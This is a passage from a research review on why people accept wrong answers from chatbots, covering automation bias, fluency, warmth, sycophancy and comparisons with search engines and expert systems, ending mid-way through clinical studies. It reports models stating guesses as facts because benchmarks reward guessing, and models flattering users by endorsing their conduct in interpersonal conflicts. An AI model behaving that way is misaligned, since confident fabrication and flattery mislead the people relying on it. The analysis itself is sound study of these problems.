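The researchers chose the error rates in all of these experiments, so the results can't show how often people act on a wrong answer in everyday use. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. On the puzzles, the wrong answer matched most people's first hunch, which made it unusually hard to notice. A wrong answer of £7 for the spoon would presumably fool fewer people. On the film questions, participants who hadn't seen the film couldn't check the answer, so they could only accept it, guess or decline. Someone at home could have searched for a picture of the uniform,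 although few people would bother for a trivia question.

Participants also had almost nothing at stake. The basic payment for the film questions was £0.30. A patient asking about chemotherapy would surely take more care than someone answering a question about a film, but she may also be less able to tell whether the answer is right.

### Whether cognitive surrender is new

Shaw and Nave offer these results as evidence for a new theory of reasoning. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, which works outside the brain and can support or replace the other two. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person keeps reasoning about the problem, from *cognitive surrender*, in which the person adopts the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

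They accept that this resembles automation bias but argue that it goes further. In their view, automation bias refers to particular errors of omission and commission, whereas a person who surrenders comes to depend on the AI generally and stops deliberating.

Their measurements don't establish that difference. To estimate how common surrender is, they took every case in which a participant consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. They counted the case as surrender if the participant adopted the answer (73.2% of cases) and as offloading if the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the participant rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

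This classification uses only the final answer, so it can't show how much anyone thought. Suppose a woman works through the mug puzzle, wrongly concludes that the spoon costs £1, and then asks the assistant, which agrees. She counts as having surrendered, although she reached that answer herself. A man who copies the assistant's right answer without reading the puzzle isn't counted.

The experiments show that people often accept a wrong answer they could have checked, which automation researchers have long called a commission error. To show that surrender is something more, researchers would need evidence of what happens before the final answer, such as whether people tried the puzzle themselves or could explain their solution.

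Shaw and Nave suggest one way to tell surrender apart from reliance on a simple rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right". If people were following such a rule, feedback that exposes the AI's errors should make them defer less. In Study 3 they did defer less, and rejections of wrong answers doubled. But they still adopted more than half of the wrong answers, so the result fits either account.

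The central criticism in *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) is that surrender is simply deference to authority, which philosophers have long studied. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it is doing the same thing. The paper predicts similar results if a confident human adviser replaced the chatbot.

In a similar comparison in their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. That counts somewhat against the prediction, but the human advisers were other participants with no special expertise. People might well defer to a doctor as much as they do to a chatbot. Even if they don't, the 18-point gap could be a difference of degree, which the critics say doesn't require a new cognitive system.

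Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also find the name "System 3" contradictory, because people can surrender only to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to can't be one of their own mind's systems. They object, too, that the theory describes people who choose to consult a chatbot, while AI increasingly filters and summarises information before anyone asks. The film experiments suggest that this difference affects whether people accept an answer less than the critics think, because the AI had about the same effect when its advice appeared automatically.

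The critics are defending their own theory, in which AI is a "System 0" that shapes what people see before they start to think. Their argument for it also weakens their main objection, because they cite evidence that AI amplifies people's biases more than other people do, which they take as a sign of more than ordinary deference.

The objection to the name seems right, and so far the experiments give little reason to treat surrender as separate from automation bias. The term is still useful for the idea that people can hand over the direction of their thinking. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes this from trust, since people may doubt a chatbot's answers but go along with them out of habit or to save effort.

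Trust seems to play a substantial part in whether people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, among people who asked the assistant and got a wrong answer, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following it. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

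## How fluent, confident and friendly language affects trust

People who trust a chatbot seem more likely to follow its wrong answers, so it matters where that trust comes from. Chatbots answer in fluent, confident and friendly language, where older software might have shown a number, a warning light or a list of links. Researchers suspect that each of these three qualities leads people to believe chatbots more than they should, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

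### Fluent writing as a sign of knowledge

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if it is easy to read. In human writing, polish is also a fairly good sign of knowledge. For example, someone who can write a clear page about inheritance tax has probably studied it.

Language models break the link between fluent language and thought. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that Descartes considered the appropriate use of words the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that Alan Turing later proposed conversation as a way to compare machines with people. Until recently, no machine conversed well enough to make this a pressing issue. Freire and colleagues use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for the impression that a text has a mind behind it because it resembles what minds produce, much as people see faces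 in clouds. Knowing that a program wrote the text may not dispel the impression.

People can believe what a chatbot says without thinking it has a mind, just as they believe calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a more direct route to trust, in which chatbots reproduce features of expert writing, such as citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone, and users mistake these for signs of reliability.

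Fluent language plausibly makes people trust an answer more, but this is mostly an inference. Drawing on earlier psychological research, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) write in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that users who lack expertise and don't make an effort will inevitably judge explanations by superficial cues such as fluency. Their own experiment doesn't test this directly, which would require comparing a fluent answer with a clumsy one that has the same content.

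### Why chatbots state guesses as facts

People who aren't sure of a date will often say so or answer vaguely, so listeners have some reason to treat a precise answer as a sign of knowledge. Chatbots often give precise answers with almost nothing to base them on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The three different dates show that the model was guessing, but someone who asked only once would have seen one exact date.

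Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first concerns initial training, when developers fit the model to a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a missing one from the others. A text that mentions many birthdays only once has probably left out many more, so the number that appear exactly once gives a rough idea of how many are missing. The researchers show that, after this training, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

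But a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so we also need to explain why later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance more often. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so it is always worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

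A penalty would change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score from guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. (For a *t* of 0.75, the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

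Training models on people's ratings of answers may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A convincing made-up answer can then get a higher rating than "I don't know."

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that does penalise wrong answers. The firm also reports how often each model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. On one of its results pages, the three lowest rates are 1%, 12% and 13%.

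These are percentages of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 15 of the other 30. Its guessing rate is 50%, and 15 of its 85 answers are wrong, or 18%. Another model answers 20 correctly and gives wrong answers to 8 of the other 80. Its guessing rate is 10%, but 8 of its 28 answers are wrong, or 29%. A user who believed every answer would be misled by a larger share of the second model's answers, even though it guesses less.

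A low guessing rate therefore doesn't show that a model knows much. The 1% rate on the results page belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right of the models listed there, at 67%, but its guessing rate is not among the three lowest.

Some models could perhaps flag their own guesses. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. So a model may have usable information that an answer is doubtful, while the user sees only a confident sentence. A later section covers experiments on whether people become more careful when a chatbot expresses uncertainty.

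### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually add a paragraph of supporting detail to their answers, which could help readers spot mistakes or simply make the answers more convincing. To test this, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, with two possible answers per question, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model, "Theta", which was right half the time. The researchers produced these answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and varied whether each came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

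| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column follows from the other two, because half of Theta's answers were right. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study had gotten wrong.

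Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase overreliance. In their study, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points and of right answers by 11 points, so people ended up with slightly more correct answers overall. If people treated more and less accurate models the same way, adding explanations would improve their results whenever the model was right more than about 30% of the time. Explanations may still do harm where a single wrong answer has very serious consequences.

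An AI's arguments can also mislead people who already have the correct answer. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students gave up a correct answer more than twice as often when the AI argued for a wrong one as when it merely stated it.

Sources were more useful because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They had this effect even though participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases that included any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still got most of these questions wrong even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer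 look trustworthy.

Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the model is right. Sources alone worked slightly better with Theta. On the same assumption about behaviour, adding an explanation would give more correct answers once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots easily exceed that on ordinary questions, though they may fall below it on the questions people find hardest to check.

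Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

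### A chatty or friendly manner

In an experiment with 477 people, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that participants considered false health information more credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment. Participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, in one case that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

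Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that a reply to one's own question seems tailor-made. Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more inclined to believe both. McVerry's account also doesn't give the size of the effect.

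The researchers also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had an optional button for checking it, and others had to click the button before they could continue. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button to check. Nearly half of those given the option clicked it, though some of them may have doubted the claim already.

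Being friendly is slightly different from being conversational. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Half got a neutral version, and the rest got the same facts with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

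Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked answers or how many questions they got right, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers (*p* = 0.030, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). Yazan and colleagues call this influence critical and suggest that when sources conflict, a warm tone pushes people towards the chatbot's answer without their noticing.

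The evidence for that is rather weak. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), as did the effect over all answers (*p* = 0.077). People may therefore have agreed more with the warm chatbot in general, or the result may be chance. Greater agreement with wrong answers also needn't lower accuracy much, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could choose another wrong one. Participants also saw only a modest difference between the versions, rating the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

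### Telling people they are right

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

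The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those given the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

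People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Developers who train models to earn high ratings may therefore be training them to flatter, and Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criticism. The result is also harder to call an error than a wrong answer in a quiz, because a forum's verdict isn't a fact. Nobody had established who was to blame for the conflicts that people brought from their own lives, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct.

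Flattered users keep their original opinions and hold them more firmly, so counting how often people switch to the AI's answer would miss this effect.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in one of the experiments with imagined conflicts. A warm, human-like tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Together with Yazan and colleagues' weak results, this suggests that telling people they are right changes their judgement more than a warm tone does.

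### Where stated trust and behaviour part

Surveys of trust may not reveal which features of a chatbot are dangerous. In another of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the same set of replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, rated its replies lower and were less keen to consult it again. Yet flattery influenced their judgement of the conflict about equally in both groups. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine may therefore lower their stated trust without making them harder to sway.

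Kim and colleagues' participants also reported feelings that didn't match what they did. Links to sources made them more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, yet they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Looking only at confidence, a researcher might have concluded that sources encourage overreliance. Explanations roughly doubled people's ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 when it was right and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong, but had a far smaller effect on how often people accepted its answers. Liao and Sundar's main result is also about perceived credibility, so we can't tell from it whether a chatty style would lead a patient to choose ginger over chemotherapy.

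A person's general trust in chatbots seems to affect whether they check a chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Of their 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at websites, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Participants rated their trust at the end, so their experience during the task may have influenced their ratings. People willing to install a tracking extension also may not be typical.

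People who opened more ordinary websites to check the chatbot's answers were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Over all six questions, trust made no detectable difference to accuracy, but the chatbot was right only half the time. If it had usually been right, the more trusting participants would probably have been more accurate overall.

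## Chatbots compared with search engines, satellite navigation and expert systems

Students in Skitka's study followed about two thirds of a warning aid's wrong instructions, and participants in Shaw and Nave's study adopted about four fifths of a chatbot's wrong answers. The two tasks were too different for us to conclude that chatbots attract more deference than older software. To find out, we need studies that compare chatbots with another tool under the same conditions.

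### What a fair comparison holds constant

Four things could make chatbot users commit more errors than users of another tool, even if both groups were equally trusting:

- **Content.** One tool may provide a clearer or fuller answer, which deserves more belief.
- **Task.** People may bring harder questions to one tool than to the other.
- **Error rate.** If one tool is wrong more often, its users will make more mistakes at the same level of deference.
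- **Cost of checking.** A person who can see five sources on one page will catch errors that she would miss if she had to go looking for them.

An experiment that holds all four constant can isolate the effect of the conversational form. But it also removes much of what makes a chatbot different in practice, since part of what a chatbot offers is a quick answer with no competing sources in view. Researchers have therefore used two designs. Some studies show people the same text in different interfaces, which controls the content, the task and the errors, but they usually measure only how credible people find the text. Others give people the same task with different tools and record their decisions, but the error rate and the effort of checking also differ between tools.

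### The same text in a different interface

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Anderl, Klein and colleagues gave 1,222 people short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Some participants read the answers on an imitation encyclopedia page, some watched a recording of a chatbot typing them out, and some heard a voice assistant speak them. All three versions contained the same information. Half of the answers contained errors, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it won't notice you.

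In both experiments, people who heard the voice assistant were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones than people who read the encyclopedia page. Part of this difference may arise because listeners couldn't reread an answer to check it. The evidence on typed chat is weaker. People who watched the chatbot did not do detectably worse than people who read the encyclopedia in the first experiment (*p* = 0.212), but they did in the second (*p* = 0.029). The paper's abstract says that people detected errors better in static text than with either conversational agent, a slightly stronger claim than these results support. The pattern was the same whether the chatbot carried ChatGPT's name or none.

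Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found that the interface had no effect on trust. They showed 606 people four texts on subjects such as Canada and the Academy Awards, as a picture of a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups. The researchers worry that people don't distinguish between ChatGPT and a human-edited encyclopedia, but they had checked the texts and found no major mistakes, so participants were right to believe the texts in every format.

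Anderl and colleagues suggest that the still pictures in this experiment made ChatGPT's conversational nature less noticeable. The lack of errors is another possible explanation, because if people mainly lose some ability to spot mistakes in a conversation, a text without mistakes won't reveal it. A later experiment supports the second explanation. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also used still pictures, but two of their four health texts were false. One promoted drinking one's own urine as a therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need drugs for it. Their 405 participants rated credibility from 1 to 5:

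| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| Chat with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format made no detectable difference to the credibility of the true texts, as in the experiment by Huschens and colleagues. The false texts were more credible in the chat window, so the effect doesn't require a moving image. They were even more credible on the forum, where the writer was supposedly a person. Forums are much older than chatbots, so if the conversational form causes the effect, the effect isn't unique to AI.

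The formats differed in other ways that could matter. The article had a photograph, and the forum writer's username suggested health expertise. The study used only two false texts, so the result may not extend to other subjects. Even in the chat window, participants rated the false texts below the midpoint of the scale, so on average they leaned towards disbelief. An effect of this size would change some people's minds about a doubtful claim but wouldn't make most people accept an absurd one.

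Conversation can also make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. They reacted much more negatively to a missing grade when it was withheld in a conversation than when it was left out of a Yelp-style review listing, and they were more likely to recall that it was missing. Perhaps people notice an unanswered question more readily than an empty field in a table. Users might be similarly alert when a chatbot declines to answer, but if it guesses instead, they have no missing answer to notice.

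### The same task with a different tool

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared decisions instead of ratings. They asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and make five choices, each between two cars. The better car was always the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine that returned links. The rest used a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that answered in sentences, gave no links and had no memory of earlier questions.

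People using the language model took about 1.6 minutes per decision, while those using the search engine took 3.4 minutes. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four decisions, at 95% and 92%. The researchers had picked the fifth decision because the model tended to get it wrong, confusing a Toyota's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats folded down. On that decision, only 47% of the people using the model chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

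Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 got a wrong answer from it on the last question, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate answers and chose the right one. Nobody caught an error, so people's success depended on how they had queried the model. Most of those who went wrong after a single query had pasted in the whole problem. All 11 people who asked four or more questions received accurate figures, so they never had to recognise an error.

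But this comparison doesn't hold the error rate constant. The researchers chose a question that the model found difficult, and they had no matching question on which the top web pages were wrong. The gap of 46 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much more people defer to a chatbot than to a search engine. Participants might have believed an incorrect car website just as readily.

Whether the model was the better tool overall depends on how often such questions come up. If we take the averages at face value, people with the model would make more correct decisions as long as fewer than about 6% of the questions were like the last one. The model's small advantage on the easy questions may be due to chance, though. If so, people using the model would be faster but somewhat less accurate whenever there were any hard questions.

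In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. The 120 participants used a similar tool built on the older GPT-3. For some of them, the tool showed a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. One group also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the question the model got wrong, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

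The colours mostly prompted people to check when they needed to. Among people who saw them and began with a complex question, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was likely to be wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right. The users in the first experiment had no sign that one answer was worse than the others, and this result suggests that their faith in the tool was not unshakeable.

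However, the test conditions favoured the colours. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the last question, so the low probabilities closely matched the errors and a second query usually fixed them. Even so, more than four in ten people who saw the colours chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, a model can also assign a high probability to a false number.

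In a much larger study, *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 1,526 Americans carried out practical search tasks with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer primary web sources, but they were faster and more likely to find the correct solution. Visiting few sources is therefore not enough to show overreliance.

Averages like these can hide how people perform when the tool is wrong. In an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), described by Yazan and colleagues, people checked factual claims using either a chatbot's explanation or passages from Wikipedia. Chatbot users were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse on claims the chatbot got wrong. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen also found that the chatbot was less useful to people who strongly believed its results were accurate. According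 to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*, their experiment had only 95 participants, and the ChatGPT users rated the quality of their information higher than the Google users did, although they were weaker at fact-checking.

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people a search engine and a GPT-3.5 chatbot side by side and asked them to think aloud while answering four health questions each. Participants answered correctly 76% of the time (13 of 17) when they used only the chatbot for a question, and 77% of the time (20 of 26) when they used only the search engine.

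These equal scores came from very different behaviour. Participants considered where a page came from in 16 of the 26 cases where they used only the search engine. In the 17 cases where they used only the chatbot, which provided no sources, the researchers saw one attempt to verify an answer, when a participant asked the chatbot for studies. Another participant said he couldn't verify the chatbot's answer and then said he would trust it completely.

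People who used both tools were right only 47% of the time, but they mostly combined them on the two hardest questions, so this doesn't show that combining them did harm. On one of these questions, whether traction helps lower back pain, 59% gave the correct answer (no) before searching and only 14% did afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7. Nearly everyone answering that question had used the search engine, alone or with the chatbot. Across all the questions, attempts to verify had almost no correlation with getting the right answer (0.03).

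Searching online does not reliably protect people from false beliefs. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate it as true. Like chatbot users, search users can believe false claims, partly because they find other pages that support them.

### Which tool people say they trust

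Survey results are mixed on whether people trust chatbots more than search engines. *A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) describes a large survey experiment at the Norwegian School of Economics in which participants rated Google as more functional and reliable than ChatGPT, but equally helpful. Telling them about ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes had no measurable effect on trust. Participants in a study by Kaiser and colleagues also preferred Google, even though people found correct solutions more often with ChatGPT.

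Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*, had 21 people look up health questions with ChatGPT and a search engine and rate their trust after each search. The ratings were higher for ChatGPT. The sample was small and came from a university campus. The answers also differed between the tools, so participants may have trusted ChatGPT more because it gave them clearer or better answers. Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, interviewed 14 people and found that some trusted ChatGPT less than the older sources. Their trust depended partly on whether they thought anyone vetted the information.

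Part of the disagreement comes from who is surveyed. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans who had used both Google and ChatGPT. Of those who used Google every day but ChatGPT less often, 83% trusted Google more. Of those who used both every day, 58% trusted ChatGPT more. These figures imply that about 44% of the whole sample trusted ChatGPT more, so the overall result would change with the mix of users. The survey doesn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people trust it or whether people who trust it use it more.

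The daily users of both tools also agreed more with the statement that they would prefer ChatGPT for its ease of use, despite incorrect or misleading information. They averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the others. Someone who knowingly accepts more errors for convenience doesn't necessarily overtrust the chatbot.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the difference between judging a tool in general and judging a particular answer. Anderl and colleagues' participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source overall, but they found the same faulty information more credible when it came from a conversational agent. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, they could truthfully say in a survey that they trust Google more and still believe more of ChatGPT's errors.

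### Deference to earlier tools

People deferred strongly to software long before they could converse with it. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked students' eye movements and found that they favoured links near the top of Google's results even when their summaries were less relevant. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* cites this work among the evidence that users often treat a high rank as a sign of reliability.

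Clicking on the top link is a milder form of deference than adopting an answer, because the user still has to read the page and can go back. But Mayerhofer and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of search results changes what people believe. They also cite studies showing that featured snippets, the short extracts that search engines display above their links, can sway people's attitudes without their noticing.

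Satellite navigation provides the clearest cases of physical harm. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected news reports of accidents and deaths linked to navigation devices. These cases show that people can follow a machine into serious danger even when it offers no fluent explanation or friendly tone. Like the AI Incident Database, though, the collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

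Expert systems are closer to chatbots, because they also give advice on questions that would otherwise need a specialist. These programs, which became popular in the 1980s, apply rules that developers collected from human experts. Dijkstra's *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999) found that people often agreed with such a system even when its advice was wrong. This result and Skitka's cockpit experiments from the same year show that people accepted machines' mistakes before language models existed. They don't show whether the habit has become stronger, because none of these researchers compared their tool with a chatbot.

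### What is different about chatbots

The tools differ in how easily a user can find out that an answer is wrong:

| Tool | Range of tasks | Sources in view | Feedback from the world | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine with links | Most factual questions, though the user has to work out the answer | A named website for each link | Depends on the question | Compare results on the same page |
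| Satellite navigation | Finding routes | None | Usually within minutes | Look at the road and the signs |
| Expert system | One specialist field | Sometimes the rules behind the advice | Often slow | Use knowledge of the field |
| Chatbot | Almost anything that involves language | Links in some answers | Seconds for some code, years or never for some advice | Open other sources or redo the work |

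Chatbots are not worse than the other tools in every respect. A driver can't see where a navigation device got its map, and a patient can't easily check an expert system's diagnosis. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code may learn within seconds that it doesn't work, sooner than a driver discovers a wrong turn. But someone who asks a chatbot how to word a will may never learn that it made a mistake, because any dispute over the will would begin after her death.

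The best-supported claim is that chatbot users check less. They asked fewer questions in an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, visited fewer sources in one by Kaiser and colleagues, and hardly verified anything in one by Mayerhofer and colleagues. The main reason may be the effort that checking takes. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a page of search results lets people see whether different sources agree. A chatbot's single answer hides any disagreement, so users have to do extra work to find it.

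This difference in design is shrinking. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe how Google places AI-written overviews above its links, while many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find. A person who reads only the overview uses a search engine much as others use a chatbot. Links make checking easier if they lead to real evidence, but Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a model may invent a source or cite a page that only repeats another one.

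There is some evidence that conversation itself makes false claims more credible, but the effect is modest and inconsistent in typed text, and it also appears with voice assistants and forums. The largest studies here found that people preferred Google to chatbots or rated it more reliable, so it isn't generally true that people trust chatbots more than older tools.

Chatbots' wider range of tasks may be the most important difference, though researchers have tested it least. A thousand routes from a navigation device give a driver good evidence about the next one, but a chatbot's record on one subject is weak evidence about another. Chatbot users therefore have many more chances to make the mistake that worried Bundy.

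Mayerhofer and colleagues cite a small example from a study by Capra and Arguello, in which people accepted unfamiliar information from a chatbot because it came with facts they already knew. Capra and Arguello call this "trust transference". Researchers could test whether it is stronger with chatbots by letting people see a tool perform well on one subject and then planting errors in another, once with a chatbot and once with separate specialised programs, but none of the experiments described here did this.

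## Whether expertise protects doctors and lawyers

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and many answered questions on subjects they knew little about. Doctors and lawyers should be better at catching a machine's errors, because they know their field and have a professional duty to check what they sign. If they nearly always caught these errors, the third premise of the argument (that nobody catches the error in time) would fail in two professions where mistakes can do a lot of harm.

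### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its errors. In a set of 40 mammograms, they made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of those mammograms.

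These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so we can't tell from them how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without advice. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment among the nine main studies in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, but warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

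The radiologists also rejected good advice. When the simulated AI's suggestion was right, both the inexperienced and the very experienced groups overrode it and misclassified the mammogram about a fifth of the time. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% correct and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so the very experienced group's judgement added only about one percentage point.

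### Doctors with flawed advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

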